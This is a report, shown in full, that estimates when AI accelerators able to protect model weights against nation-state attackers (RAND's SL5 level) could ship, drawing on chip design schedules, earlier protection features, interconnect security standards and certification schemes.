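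Thiergart did not say what she measured the three years from. If she meant that work should have started in 2022, a five-year programme would have finished in 2027, at the end of the period in which she wanted it done. That match is weak support for the five-year figure, because she knew RAND's study and may have had its estimate in mind.

By March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues were giving 2028/2029 as the target date. They describe the goal in one place as achieving security against nation states by then, and in another as preserving the option to do so, meaning that a company could activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Under the second description, SL5 could start operating as late as the middle of 2030, if the option exists only at the end of 2029 and a company decides to use it immediately.

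The six-month limit also means that a company must have the right accelerators on site, or at least on order, before it decides that a new model needs SL5. If a well-prepared company makes that decision in January 2029, it can spend the next six months moving the weights into an enclave, cutting network connections and restricting access to staff it has already vetted. It cannot design a new chip in that time, and it probably could not obtain and install enough of an existing one. For SL5 to be a real option in 2028 or 2029, SL5-capable chips therefore have to ship by then.

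In an appendix on unresolved matters, Thiergart and colleagues list the availability of suitable accelerators "in time for deployment" as an open question. The next entry concerns defences against composition attacks, which are unproven. This could delay the chip even if a manufacturer is willing to build it, because nobody yet knows exactly which defence to build.

The schedule is also tight for new hardware. The draft was published in March 2026, about 21 months before the start of 2028 and 45 months before the end of 2029. A feature that takes four years from first discussion to finished product would arrive after 2029 unless a manufacturer was already working on it.

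The target has probably slipped, though the evidence is thin. The Institute for Security and Technology's undated web page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives no year and describes an option "in the coming years", with activation in three to six months. The page probably dates from between Thiergart's talk and the March 2026 draft, because it mentions about 50 participants, while the talk mentioned about 40 people and the draft describes a technical track of 100.

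| Version | Option available | Activation after a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Thiergart, May 2025 | Within three years, so by May 2028 | Not given |
| Institute for Security and Technology, undated | "In the coming years" | 3–6 months |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | 2028/2029 | Within six months |

In the ten months between the talk and the draft, the latest acceptable date moved from May 2028 to as late as December 2029, a difference of 19 months. But the draft's "2028/2029" also includes the first half of 2028, so the Task Force's goal may only have become less precise. Two dated statements are too few to calculate a rate of delay.

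The Institute for Security and Technology page also contains the closest thing to a forecast from the Task Force. It describes SL5 as likely to come too late "on the default path", meaning after AI systems can automate AI research. This forecast gives no year, but it shows that when the Task Force set its target, it expected companies to miss it without a change of course.

### A forecast for late 2027

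*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) predicts an earlier date than the Task Force's target. It supplements *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. In the scenario, China steals the leading American company's most advanced model in early 2027. The US government finds out within a month and helps the company improve its security. The company's weights reach SL5 in late 2027, a few months after China's national AI project does.

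Dean estimates that going from SL3 to SL5 takes about 12 months with a top-priority government effort. For the company to reach SL5 by December 2027, such an effort would have to be under way by about the end of 2026. His date therefore depends on a government decision as well as engineering speed. He acknowledges that many of his predictions are very uncertain and gives no probability of SL5 by the end of 2027.

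He also uses his own definition of the level, which requires a 95% chance of defeating an OC5 attacker who tries to steal the weights in under two months. This sounds stricter than RAND's wording, in which a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, but it covers only a short period. If an attacker made twelve such attempts in a row over two years, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the defender would have about a 54% chance (0.95^12) of stopping them all. Under the same assumption, the 80 to 90% chance over two years that a LessWrong commenter suggested as a definition of state-proof security would require about a 98 to 99% chance of stopping each attempt.

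Dean used anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops to inform some of his estimates. Respondents largely agreed that AI companies would need government help to implement SL5, and there was some agreement that implementation would require top-priority help and take more than six months. The polls support Dean's view that the task is hard, but "more than six months" is only a minimum, so they don't show whether it would take one year or ten.

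Dean's forecast provides little information about accelerators. The measures he describes for late 2027 are mainly government support, strict separation of staff and information, and networks without outside connections. A company could do all of these with the chips it already owns, so Dean might be right about SL5 by his definition even if no accelerator met the Task Force's requirements. Using late 2027 as the date of an SL5-capable chip would assume a hardware development that Dean's scenario does not include.

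### The dates side by side

The table gives the exact event each date refers to. Where an author gave a length of time, the implied year is calculated from the date of the statement.

| Author and date | Event | Kind of statement and condition | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish, February 2024, citing RAND's 2023 interim report | Some of the research and development for SL5 is finished | Conditional estimate of up to five years from the start of work | 2028, if work began in 2023 |
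| RAND, 2024 | All SL5 measures are in place | Conditional estimate of "years" for some measures, probably with government help | None |
| SecurityWeek, 2024, reporting on RAND | The necessary measures, including secure decryption hardware, are deployed | Conditional estimate of up to five years from the start of work | 2029, if work began in 2024 |
| Dean, April 2025 | The leading US company's weights reach his version of SL5 | Forecast within a scenario, with a top-priority government effort | Late 2027 |
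| Thiergart, May 2025 | The necessary infrastructure work is done | Date of need, based on how soon human-level AI might arrive | 2026–2027 |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | US companies have the option to deploy SL5 | Target | 2028 at the latest |
| Nevo, 2025 | Government has coordinated a national effort for two to three years | Proposal that depends on government action | 2027–2028 for coordination, none for hardware |
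| Institute for Security and Technology, undated | US companies have the option to reach SL5 | Target | None |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Companies have the option to activate SL5 within six months | Target | 2028–2029, with activation up to mid-2030 |
| RAND, August 2026 | An SL5 facility for running finished models can be built | Claim of feasibility, with no construction time | None |

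### How much weight the dates can bear

The ten rows come from roughly three sources of judgement: RAND, the Task Force and Dean. Nevo led RAND's 2024 study, wrote the 2025 proposal and was one of the two authors SecurityWeek interviewed. Ladish took the five-year figure from RAND and said that conversations with Nevo and Lahav had influenced his thinking. Four rows come from the Task Force. Dean worked separately, though he started from RAND's security levels.

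Even these three are not fully independent. The acknowledgements in RAND's 2024 study and the Task Force's draft both include Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, a former head of security at Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, who held the same role at Google Cloud. Consulting the same specialists is sensible when few people know the subject, but a mistaken belief they share, for example about how quickly chip companies respond to customers, could affect both organisations' dates.

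Employees of the companies that design accelerators are best placed to estimate when one able to resist state attackers will be available. Thiergart and colleagues say that chip providers took part in the Task Force's executive track, but their preliminary list of acknowledgements names nobody from Nvidia or AMD. The Task Force may have learned about future products in private, but if so, it was not reassured enough to remove accelerators from the list of open questions. Their presence on that list is perhaps the most informative fact about such accelerators in any of these documents.

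Several of the people who proposed these dates also want their readers to act. The Task Force needs AI companies to invest in buildings and write requirements into purchase contracts years in advance. A goal of 2040 would not persuade the companies to start now, and a goal of 2027 would look impossible, so 2028/2029 is useful for recruiting them whether or not it is likely. Nevo was asking the government for a programme, and a plan of two to three years is easier to approve than one of ten. The dates may still be right, but their proponents would have had reason to choose similar ones even if they privately expected a delay.

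None of the statements gives a probability for its date, so a reader cannot tell whether the Task Force regards 2029 as nearly certain or as unlikely but worth attempting. A target usually assumes that every step succeeds, so the date can be achievable and still improbable. Suppose that an SL5-capable chip by the end of 2029 requires a manufacturer to have committed to the features early enough, the design to stay on schedule, and the protection to survive serious testing. If each step has an illustrative 60% chance, given success in the previous ones, the chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%.

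It will also be hard to tell whether the Task Force has met its goal, because a company that never activates SL5 never shows that it could have done so within six months. On 1 January 2030, the Task Force might reasonably claim that the option exists even if nobody has tried it. The test could be more definite for accelerators, because outsiders can check whether a chip with the required features is on sale, even before anyone knows how well it resists attack.

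For the accelerator, 2028/2029 is therefore an early date that a successful effort might reach, and more than half of the probability should fall after it. Under the five-year estimate, even work that began with RAND's full study would finish only in 2029. A manufacturer could change this forecast by announcing a product that controls its own memory isolation and resists an attacker who opens the package. The announced date would still be a target, but it would come from a company that knows its own design schedule.

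## How long it takes to build new protection into an accelerator

If a manufacturer accepted the SL5 Task Force's full list of requirements in January 2027, it would probably ship the chip in volume in 2031 or later, because the tamper protection has no clear precedent on a chip as large and hot as an AI accelerator. If its engineers already knew how to build every feature, it could probably ship between mid-2029 and mid-2030. Most of the time goes into designing and checking the chip before manufacturing starts.

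### From requirements to volume production

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides chip development into thirteen steps, many of which overlap. In the first, planning, the manufacturer sets targets for speed, power, size, cost and release date, and management decides whether to fund the project. At this stage, a security feature competes with features that make the chip faster, since both take up silicon and power. The primer warns that being one year late can ruin a product's chances in a market where performance doubles every few years.

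Engineers next set the requirements for each part and design the architecture. They divide the chip into blocks, give each block an area and decide how data will move between them. For an SL5-capable accelerator, they would also decide at this stage where to put the encryption circuits and whether the accelerator or the host controls access to memory. Changing these decisions later could mean moving blocks that other teams have already designed, so Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to state their requirements by this stage.

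The engineers then describe the circuits in register transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies what happens at every tick of the chip's clock. In most modern chips that combine many functions, only about 20 to 30% of the RTL is new, and the rest comes from suppliers or earlier products. A manufacturer can therefore license a finished encryption block instead of designing one, though an OC5 attacker could also target the supplier.

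Verification, which is checking that the design does what it should, can take up to 70% of the effort. Engineers simulate the chip with millions of random inputs and use formal verification for some parts. Wong and colleagues give the example of proving that only privileged software can use a particular register, which is close to what memory isolation requires. Formal tools work poorly on the wide arithmetic blocks that make up much of an accelerator. They also check a description of the circuits, so they cannot show whether someone with a drill and a probe could read a key from the finished chip.

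Once the tests pass, the team freezes the RTL and allows only corrections. Software converts the RTL into logic gates, places them on the chip and connects them. After a last round of checks, the team tapes out the design. Firmware teams start work before then by running the RTL on emulators at about 50 MHz, which is many times slower than the real chip but fast enough to start an operating system.

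TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* puts the typical development time of an advanced chip at 18 to 24 months, "and often longer", and compares this with a project that ended at tape-out. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, gives about 18 months from RTL to the first tests of real chips. The two figures are consistent. If manufacturing takes two to four of the 18 months in *Defying Moore*, RTL and physical design take 14 to 16, which leaves two to ten months of TechTime's 18 to 24 for the architecture. Neither figure includes the time a company spends deciding whether it wants a feature.

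Wong and colleagues put the time from tape-out to the first chips at 8 to 12 weeks in one place, and the time in the factory at three to four months in another. A manufacturer can pay for priority and save several weeks. Engineers then package the chips, check them for faults and run some of them hot, usually for 72 to 168 hours, to find those that would fail early. No one can attack the real package before this stage.

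The first version of a chip rarely goes on sale. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on application-specific and other integrated circuits said their first silicon succeeded, down from 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that the figure was once around 30%. Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the fall since then is better established than the longer decline. Respondents named security among the causes of redesigns, along with logic errors, firmware, power and timing.

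A small redesign changes only some of the metal wiring. A large one repeats design, verification and layout, and usually needs a complete new set of masks, the templates the factory uses to print the circuits. A set for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars. Fixing a misplaced tamper sensor or a root of trust that leaks its key is likely to require a large redesign.

Volume production starts once a version passes its tests. Electrek puts the time from tape-out to volume production at 12 to 18 months for a car-grade accelerator such as Tesla's AI5. Data-centre chips may take less time because they don't need to meet the same reliability standards as car chips, but their packages are more complicated, so 12 to 18 months is a reasonable range for them too.

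### Why a new chip every year does not mean a one-year design

AMD, Nvidia and the large cloud companies have committed to annual releases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside the AI accelerator arms race*. They can do this because they develop several generations at once. If each chip takes three years, a company has about three in progress at any time. A buyer who asks for a new feature today can usually get it only in the one started most recently.

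The latest roadmaps show this overlap:

- **Nvidia.** Rubin began shipping in August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* reported earlier that the Rubin GPU, the Vera CPU and the chips that connect them had all reached the factory. A buyer who wanted a different root of trust in Rubin would have needed to ask well before then.
- **AMD.** AMD launched its Helios rack in 2026 with chips from the Instinct MI400 series, and MI500 should follow in 2027. AMD was already working with customers on MI500 when it began sending out samples of MI450, as Zafar, in *AMD’s Lisa Su Pushes Back on GPU Cannibalization Fears*, reported.
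- **Google.** The company announced its eighth generation of TPUs in April 2026, with one chip for training and another for inference. Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, described them as "coming soon". Bajarin (2026), in *Google’s TPU Strategy Offers a Clearer View of the Next AI Bottleneck*, writes that Google designs for the workloads it expects two to three years ahead.

A sensor that needs an unusual material or extra layer in the silicon would have to be discussed even earlier, when the largest customers can influence the manufacturing process. They get access more than three years before production. To use a new process, a company needs the factory's design kit, a set of files that describes what the factory can make. Intel gave early customers version 0.3 of the kit for its 18A process by September 2022 and launched its own processors on 18A in January 2026, about three years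 and four months later.

### A manufacturer that accepts the requirements in January 2027

Suppose a manufacturer releases a new accelerator every July and accepts all of the Task Force's requirements in January 2027. The table shows how far along each generation would be by then under two schedules. The shorter schedule allows 18 months from the start of design to tape-out and 12 months from tape-out to volume production. The longer one allows 24 months and 18 months for the same stages.

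| Generation in volume by | January 2027, shorter schedule | January 2027, longer schedule |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | Taped out six months ago | Taped out a year ago |
| July 2028 | Tapes out in six months | Taping out now |
| July 2029 | Design is starting | Design started a year ago |
| July 2030 | Design starts in a year | Design is starting |

Under either schedule, the 2027 and 2028 chips are too far along for the manufacturer to add a memory encryption circuit or a layer of sensors, though it might still change their firmware. The 2029 chip can include the new features only on the shorter schedule, so a slower manufacturer would have to wait for 2030.

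If the companies keep to annual releases, their 2029 products would be Nvidia's third generation after Rubin, AMD's second after MI500, and Google's eleventh generation of TPUs. A company could skip a year or release a faster version of an old design under a new name, and the features would then arrive later.

| | Shorter schedule | Longer schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements accepted, design starts | January 2027 | January 2027 |
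| Tape-out | July 2028 | January 2029 |
| First silicon | September 2028 | May 2029 |
| Volume production | July 2029 | July 2030 |
| Volume production after one extra redesign | November 2029 | July 2031 |

The last row adds four months to the shorter schedule and twelve to the longer one. Time at the factory accounts for two of the four months and four of the twelve, in line with the figures from Wong and colleagues. The remaining two and eight months are assumptions, because the time needed for a fix depends on the fault. Two months might be enough to find a wiring mistake, correct it and repeat the tests, while eight would allow time to redesign a root of trust and verify it again.

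This row may count some delays twice. Nearly every project now needs a second version, so a normal allowance of 12 to 18 months probably includes time for at least one small redesign. But ordinary tests don't reveal a weak tamper sensor, because a chip with one still runs models at full speed and passes every performance test. The manufacturer learns of the weakness only when a skilled team attacks the package, perhaps after customers have ordered the chip.

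At that point the manufacturer would have a strong reason not to delay. Wong and colleagues write that even a three-month delay costs billions of dollars, far more than a new set of masks. Unless a large customer refused to accept the chip, the company would probably sell it with the weakness and fix it in the next generation. Outsiders would see no delay, but the first accelerator that resisted the attack would arrive a year late.

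The largest uncertainty in these schedules is whether design can start in January 2027, because engineers must first know what to build. They probably do for signed firmware, attestation and encrypted links, which exist in current products, and for memory isolation, which a research design has demonstrated. They probably don't yet know how to specify tamper protection across the compute cores and their memory, or a defence against composition attacks that works for training.

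Chip companies call the search for a workable method "pathfinding". Cutress, the interviewer in *An Interview with AMD CTO Mark Papermaster*, drew on his conversations with chip architects to contrast a chip cycle of two or three years with "five and seven years of pathfinding" and work with factories. He did not say whether the two periods run one after the other. In Stratechery's *An Interview with AMD CEO Lisa Su About Solving Hard Problems*, Su said it can take five years or longer to get from the first concept to a technology that is ready.

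Counting from January 2027, the complete chip would arrive between 2032 and 2034 if Cutress meant five to seven years in total. If a separate chip cycle follows the pathfinding, it could arrive as late as 2037. A manufacturer that has already studied tamper protection in private could be much faster, and outsiders would not know. A manufacturer could also ship isolation and signed workloads first, in 2029 or 2030, and add physical protection one or two generations later.

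### How long earlier protections took

Past cases help test these schedules because they include the delays that plans leave out. For each case, the table gives the earliest known start, the first silicon that could run the feature, and when customers could use it.

| Protection | Start | First silicon | Usable product | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's confidential computing on one GPU | About late 2019, first research | Hopper, by July 2023 | July 2023, general availability in 2024 | Nearly 4 years to first shipment, 4 to 5 to general availability |
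| Nvidia's extension to eight GPUs | 2023, first release for one GPU | The same Hopper chips | Probably 2025 | About 2 years |
| AMD's SEV to SEV-SNP | 2017, SEV on sale | Early 2020s | Early 2020s | About 3 years or more |
| Intel's TDX to TDX Connect | Early 2023, public disclosure | Xeon 6, by 2025 | Expected later in 2025 | More than 2 years after disclosure |
| Cryptographic modules that erase their keys | Not established | Not established | On sale for many years | Not established |

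The dates for Nvidia's first version come from elsiejang1, who heard at a workshop in October 2025 that Nvidia had begun the research six years earlier. This case is the most useful because it concerns an AI accelerator and starts with research rather than a working product. It also took longer than the schedules above. If the manufacturer in the example took as long, its first chips would ship in late 2030 and the feature would be generally available in 2031.

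A frontier model does not fit on one GPU, so the second row matters as much as the first. NVIDIA's *Announcing NVIDIA Secure AI General Availability* lists an operating system from April 2025 among the supported software, which suggests a release in that year. Extending protection to multiple GPUs needed no new GPU, yet it came about two years after the first release. Gaps that seem to need only a firmware update may therefore take longer to close than expected. Nvidia took between five and six years to go from its first research to a protected group of eight GPUs, even without encrypting the links between them. If a new effort started in January 2027 and took as long, it would finish in 2032.

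Intel's case shows a different delay, which is that customers can't use a feature involving several companies until all of them have finished their parts. TDX Connect encrypts the connection between a protected virtual machine and a device such as a GPU. When Intel announced that many Xeon 6 processors supported it, customers still could not use it. In *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6*, Intel employee AnandP expected operating systems and devices to be ready only later in 2025, and Microsoft described its own support as being in early development. An accelerator that protects itself without the CPU's help would avoid some of this waiting, which is an argument for the Task Force's design apart from security.

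All of these intervals could mislead, mostly by being too short. None of the processors' designers had to protect a chip that draws about a kilowatt, with separate memory beside its compute cores, against a state with physical access. The CPU features and Nvidia's first version mainly keep out other software, so engineers could develop them with the usual simulation and verification tools. Physical protection has to work in a real package with coolant, vibration and repairs, and engineers can only find out whether it does by building it.

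Cryptographic modules are the closest precedent for building physical protection into an accelerator, because they had to resist physical attack. But an accelerator is much harder to enclose, so even knowing exactly how long a module took to develop would not help much in estimating how long an accelerator would take.

The intervals could also overestimate how long new protection would take. According to elsiejang1, Nvidia started its work because one customer asked for it, so the project may have had few engineers at first. AMD and Intel were improving features already on sale and had no urgent need to finish quickly. If several large customers made SL5 a condition of purchase, a manufacturer could put far more people on the work.

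Promised dates also need to be corrected for delays. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in June 2024 that AI5 would be in vehicles in the second half of 2025. He called the design finished in July 2025, but it taped out only in April 2026, and Tesla had by then moved volume production to mid-2027, a delay of 18 to 24 months. Tesla may be an extreme case, but Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study*, which summarizes results from 604 participants, 320 of them on chip projects like these, found that most projects were behind schedule. The longer of the two schedules is therefore closer to a normal outcome than to a pessimistic one.

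### What could shorten the schedule

The best evidence that AI can speed up chip design is Jalapeño, an accelerator that OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom to run language models. OpenAI (2026) says the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and believes this is the fastest development of an advanced chip of its type. By June 2026, samples were running models in a laboratory at the intended speed and power, and OpenAI planned to begin deployment by the end of the year.

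If the manufacturer in the example matched those nine months, it would tape out in October 2027 and reach volume between October 2028 and April 2029. Its first deployment might come sooner. OpenAI had working samples on 24 June, so its design must have gone to the factory by about April, and a first deployment at the end of December would come about eight months later. If the manufacturer matched that as well, it would take 17 months in total and first deploy in about June 2028. This is the earliest date that any of the evidence supports, and it falls within the Task Force's target of 2028/2029.

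However, there are good reasons not to expect it. The nine-month figure is OpenAI's own, and it counts from an "initial design" that the company does not define. OpenAI credits close work between its hardware and software teams, Broadcom's experience and the use of OpenAI's own models, but does not say how much time each saved. Broadcom also has a stock of proven circuits for fast connections that customers can reuse, while no such stock exists for protecting a large accelerator against someone who opens it.

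Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* treats the chip's nine-month timeline as the most important part of OpenAI's announcement, if it holds up, because custom AI chips normally take several years. The announcement covers performance, power and cost but mentions no security features. Jalapeño may still have some, but its timeline cannot show how quickly a company could add the SL5 requirements.

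AI helps most where a computer can score the result. Software can try thousands of layouts and measure the speed, power and area of each, and chip companies already use AI tools for this. Resistance to a state laboratory can't be scored this way, because the attack that matters may be one the designers have not thought of. AI could still help by searching the RTL for mistakes, and Siemens reports that engineers have begun to use it for test generation, debugging and formal verification. This has not yet raised the share of projects whose first silicon works, which fell to 5% in the same study.

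TweakTown reported that Su expects AI to help AMD design its next GPU "much faster and more reliably", but not to design the chip itself. The evidence so far seems to support this. AI may shorten the work before tape-out by several months, possibly more than a year. It does much less to shorten manufacturing, heat testing or the testing of finished packages against physical attacks.

Large buyers could shorten the wait more than better tools could, because the schedule starts only when a manufacturer accepts the requirements. One customer was enough to get Nvidia to start work. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, listed TPUs with confidential computing under the highest security level of its safety framework in May 2024, but in October 2025 a Google representative told the workshop that more demand might get the feature onto the TPU roadmap, according to elsiejang1. On the schedules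 above, a design that began that month would reach volume production between April 2028 and April 2029 and would offer only the basic protection that Nvidia has sold since 2023.

Developers that design their own chips don't have to negotiate with a chip vendor over security features. OpenAI called in May 2024 for trusted computing to extend into AI accelerators, and it could make that a requirement for the successors to its Jalapeño chip. Companies new to chip design tend to make more mistakes, though. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* found the decline in first-silicon success especially pronounced among companies that used to buy chips and now design them, including large cloud providers.

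Military anti-tamper technology could shorten the pathfinding, which is the longest and least certain part of the estimate. If a government method suited an accelerator, the date for the full list could move from 2032 towards 2029 or 2030, the dates in the basic schedule. Nevo proposes funding the transfer of this technology through federal research grants for small businesses. He also proposes that a government agency maintain test sites where specialists attack AI hardware and measure its side channels. The test sites might be the more valuable idea, since they could reveal a weak sensor on a test chip before the manufacturer commits a whole product to it. The government would first have to agree to share the technology, and any months spent on that decision would reduce the time saved.

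### What could lengthen it

Each new protection makes an already difficult chip design harder. Wong and colleagues estimate that chip complexity grows by about 50% a year and designers' productivity by only about 20%. The work per chip therefore grows by about 25% a year (1.5/1.2), so the 2029 generation would need nearly twice the engineering of the 2026 one, even without new protections such as tamper sensors. Experienced people are also scarce, since a third of American semiconductor workers are over 55 and many young engineers prefer software.

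The newest accelerators are harder to protect because they combine several dies (separate pieces of silicon). AMD's MI455X, from its 2026 generation, has 12 logic dies in one package with stacked memory. Unencrypted data may pass between dies, so the protection has to cover every die and the connections between them. If a manufacturer needs a different sensor for each type of die, it has to verify several designs instead of the one an older chip needed.

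Even protection that works could be delayed if it slows the accelerator too much, as happened with the link encryption that Nvidia abandoned on Hopper. Encrypting the accelerator's own memory could cause the same problem, since that memory carries far more data than the links. If a manufacturer discovers after tape-out that the encryption makes the chip too slow, it can disable the circuit and try again in the next generation. A feature built into the 2029 chip would then not be usable until the 2030 one.

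Reconciling tamper protection with the cooling and repair of racks may be harder. Engineers would need to test any solution for months in working racks, because if each chip's sensor gave just one false alarm a year, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have the keys of about 11 chips erased every hour. These tests can't start until there are packages to put in the racks, so they come late in the schedule.

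Weak demand is probably the most likely cause of a long delay. Few buyers need protection from an OC5 attacker, but all of them pay for the extra silicon if the manufacturer puts it in every chip. A separate version for secure facilities would spare the other buyers that cost, but it would need its own masks, tests and packaging for few sales. A company could reasonably wait until a standard exists or a government promises to buy. If that takes until January 2029, when pathfinding for tamper protection might not even have begun, the same schedules lead to volume production between July 2031 and July 2032.

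## Standards, testing and certification

A manufacturer can ship an SL5-capable accelerator before the industry agrees on shared protocols, because it can design both ends of every connection itself. Proving that the chip resists a state attacker will probably take longer. No existing certificate covers that claim, and many of the people best able to test it work for governments.

### Why chips from different makers need shared protocols

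Suppose a developer wants to send weights from a TEE on an Intel CPU to an AMD GPU. The CPU must check that the device is a genuine AMD GPU, encrypt the connection, and make sure that other software on the host cannot change the GPU's settings after the check. Each step requires Intel and AMD to have agreed on the messages their chips exchange.

Without a shared protocol, companies can agree privately on how to connect their products. *TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP)*, a set of personal notes, says that connecting Nvidia GPUs to AMD's confidential virtual machines once required cooperation between Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft's Azure cloud. This becomes impractical as the number of products grows. Three CPU families and five kinds of accelerator would need 15 separate arrangements, but only eight implementations of a shared protocol.

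Three of the shared protocols protect the connection between a CPU and a device, which in most servers is PCI Express (PCIe):

- **SPDM** (Security Protocol and Data Model) defines the messages that devices exchange for attestation and for agreeing on the keys of an encrypted session.
- **PCIe IDE** (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts the traffic on the link and detects changes to it, so a probe on the connection can neither read the data nor alter it unnoticed.
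- **TDISP** (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) protects the device's controls as well as its data. Host software can configure the device at first, but the device then locks its settings. If anyone changes a locked setting, the device goes into an error state and the virtual machine stops trusting it.

*PCIe Security*, an online tutorial, explains how the first two fit together:

1. The host uses SPDM to check the device's identity.
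2. The host and the device set up an encrypted SPDM session.
3. They use this session to exchange the keys for IDE.
4. Each side loads the keys into its hardware.
5. The hardware encrypts all further traffic on the link.

TDISP then assigns the device, or part of it, to one virtual machine. Only authorised TEEs can control the assigned parts, according to conference slides (Conference Concepts, 2025).

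UALink connects accelerators directly to one another, as Nvidia's NVLink does, but any manufacturer can build chips for it. Its security features encrypt the traffic between accelerators and authenticate the chips.

| Protocol | Specification | Early use with accelerators or their hosts | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPDM | December 2019 | Nvidia Hopper, 2023 | 3½ years |
| PCIe IDE | Planned for September 2020, later part of PCIe 6.0 | Intel Xeon 6 with TDX Connect, 2025 | 4 to 5 years |
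| TDISP | By January 2023 | Intel Xeon 6 with TDX Connect, 2025 | At least 2 years |
| UALink | April 2025 | AMD Helios, 2026, though use of the security features is not established | Not established |

The SPDM date comes from the *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* version history published by DMTF, the industry body that maintains the protocol. Solomon wrote in January 2023, in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*, that PCI-SIG, the group behind PCIe, had recently introduced TDISP after almost two years of development.

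Hardware that supports a standard also needs support from the operating system. Linux, the most common server operating system, did not include the basic infrastructure for IDE and TDISP until version 6.19, around the end of 2025, about three years after the TDISP specification was published. Linux developers had to reconcile different workarounds that manufacturers had written for the same problem.

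ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) made SPDM an international standard in February 2026, more than six years after its first version. The wait did not delay vendors, and Nvidia had shipped products that used SPDM well before then.

New versions of SPDM also take time to be adopted. According to PQShield's *Post-quantum security in platform management*, SPDM 1.4, published in May 2025, is the first version with authentication and key exchange designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. But *TEE-IO Device Validation Utility*, Intel's tool for checking that other companies' devices work with its processors, lists SPDM 1.2.2. PCI-SIG's *Specifications* includes a revision that adapts PCIe to SPDM 1.2.

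This matters for an accelerator that ships in 2031 and stays in use until the late 2030s. Its manufacturer burns the identity key into the chip and cannot replace it. If a state built a large enough quantum computer during those years, it could forge the signatures of a chip that used the older algorithms. A designer starting in 2027 should therefore plan for the newer version, even if the surrounding products do not yet support it.

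A mistake in a shared protocol can also affect every company that follows it. Vulners' *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* reports several flaws in the IDE specification itself that an attacker with local access could exploit. Intel's validation tool might not catch such flaws, because it checks whether devices follow the protocols and work together.

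### Whether the first secure accelerator has to wait

The first SL5-capable accelerator needs few of these standards. The SL5 draft requires encrypted links between accelerators and gives NVLink, UALink and custom designs as examples, so a manufacturer could use its own protocol. Nvidia has already done this with its Blackwell GPUs, which have circuits for encrypting NVLink traffic and went on sale before the first UALink specification came out.

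TDISP was designed to let a device join a TEE that runs on the CPU, whereas the draft calls for the accelerator to protect the weights from the CPU. Because only the accelerator would decrypt the weights, they would stay secret even on an unencrypted PCIe link. IDE would add a useful second layer of protection, but the manufacturer need not wait for it. The accelerator must still prove its identity, which it can do with SPDM or a private equivalent.

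Device authentication began with an Intel specification for checking a device's identity and firmware, published in March 2018 and described in Firmware Security's *Intel publishes PCIe Device Security Enhancements spec* (2018). DMTF released the first version of SPDM 21 months later. Intel now advises against using its own specification in new products and refers designers to SPDM and the related PCIe standards.

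A protected accelerator could follow the same course, with one manufacturer shipping a private design and a committee later turning the useful parts into a standard. The private design might be less secure at first, because fewer outsiders could examine it, but the manufacturer would not have to wait for competitors to agree.

A developer that wants chips from several makers to pass weights directly to each other within one protected system would wait longer. If the companies started work in January 2027 on a protocol that lets such accelerators share weights without trusting the host, and matched TDISP's pace, they would publish it around the end of 2028, and Linux would include basic support around the end of 2031. The chip with full tamper protection would probably also arrive in 2031 or later, so the two efforts could run in parallel. If the companies started only after the first such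 chip shipped in 2031, the protocol would not be in general use until about 2036.

Most developers can avoid this wait, even if they own several kinds of accelerator, by putting each maker's chips in a separate weight enclave. The draft already forbids direct network connections between enclaves, so the different kinds of chip never need to authenticate each other. The service that releases the decryption keys has to verify every maker's attestations, but the developer can write that software itself. However, the developer cannot combine the separate groups of chips to train one large model in the usual way.

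### What existing certificates test

A protocol can show that a chip holds the right key, but not how hard it would be to steal that key. Buyers therefore need separate evidence of how well the chip resists physical attack. The two best-known civilian schemes for providing it are FIPS 140-3 and the Common Criteria.

FIPS 140-3 covers cryptographic modules, which are devices or programs that encrypt data and store keys. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and NIST and its Canadian partner review the results before issuing a certificate. The table lists the physical requirements of the standard's four levels and what each level might achieve if a manufacturer applied it to an accelerator's whole package.

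| Level | Main physical requirement | Possible result for an accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts | An attacker could open the package without leaving clear signs |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | An inspector could notice the attack, perhaps after the weights had gone |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and erasure of secrets when someone opens a cover | A sensor under the lid might pass, although an attacker could try to drill around it |
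| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, and protection against abnormal temperature and voltage | The attacker would have to defeat sensors around the whole package |

Level 4 comes closest to the SL5 draft's goals for an accelerator, but the draft requires only Level 3, and only for the encryptors that connect buildings. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether Level 3 is enough. They note that government users and their contractors can buy encryptors that the National Security Agency (NSA) has certified as Type 1, a higher standard, and list the choice between the two as an open question.

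A certificate can also cover much less of a chip than its buyer assumes, because the manufacturer defines the boundary of the module being tested. An accelerator maker could obtain a valid certificate by submitting only the small block that stores the chip's keys. The test would then not cover the compute cores and memory, which hold the weights in readable form.

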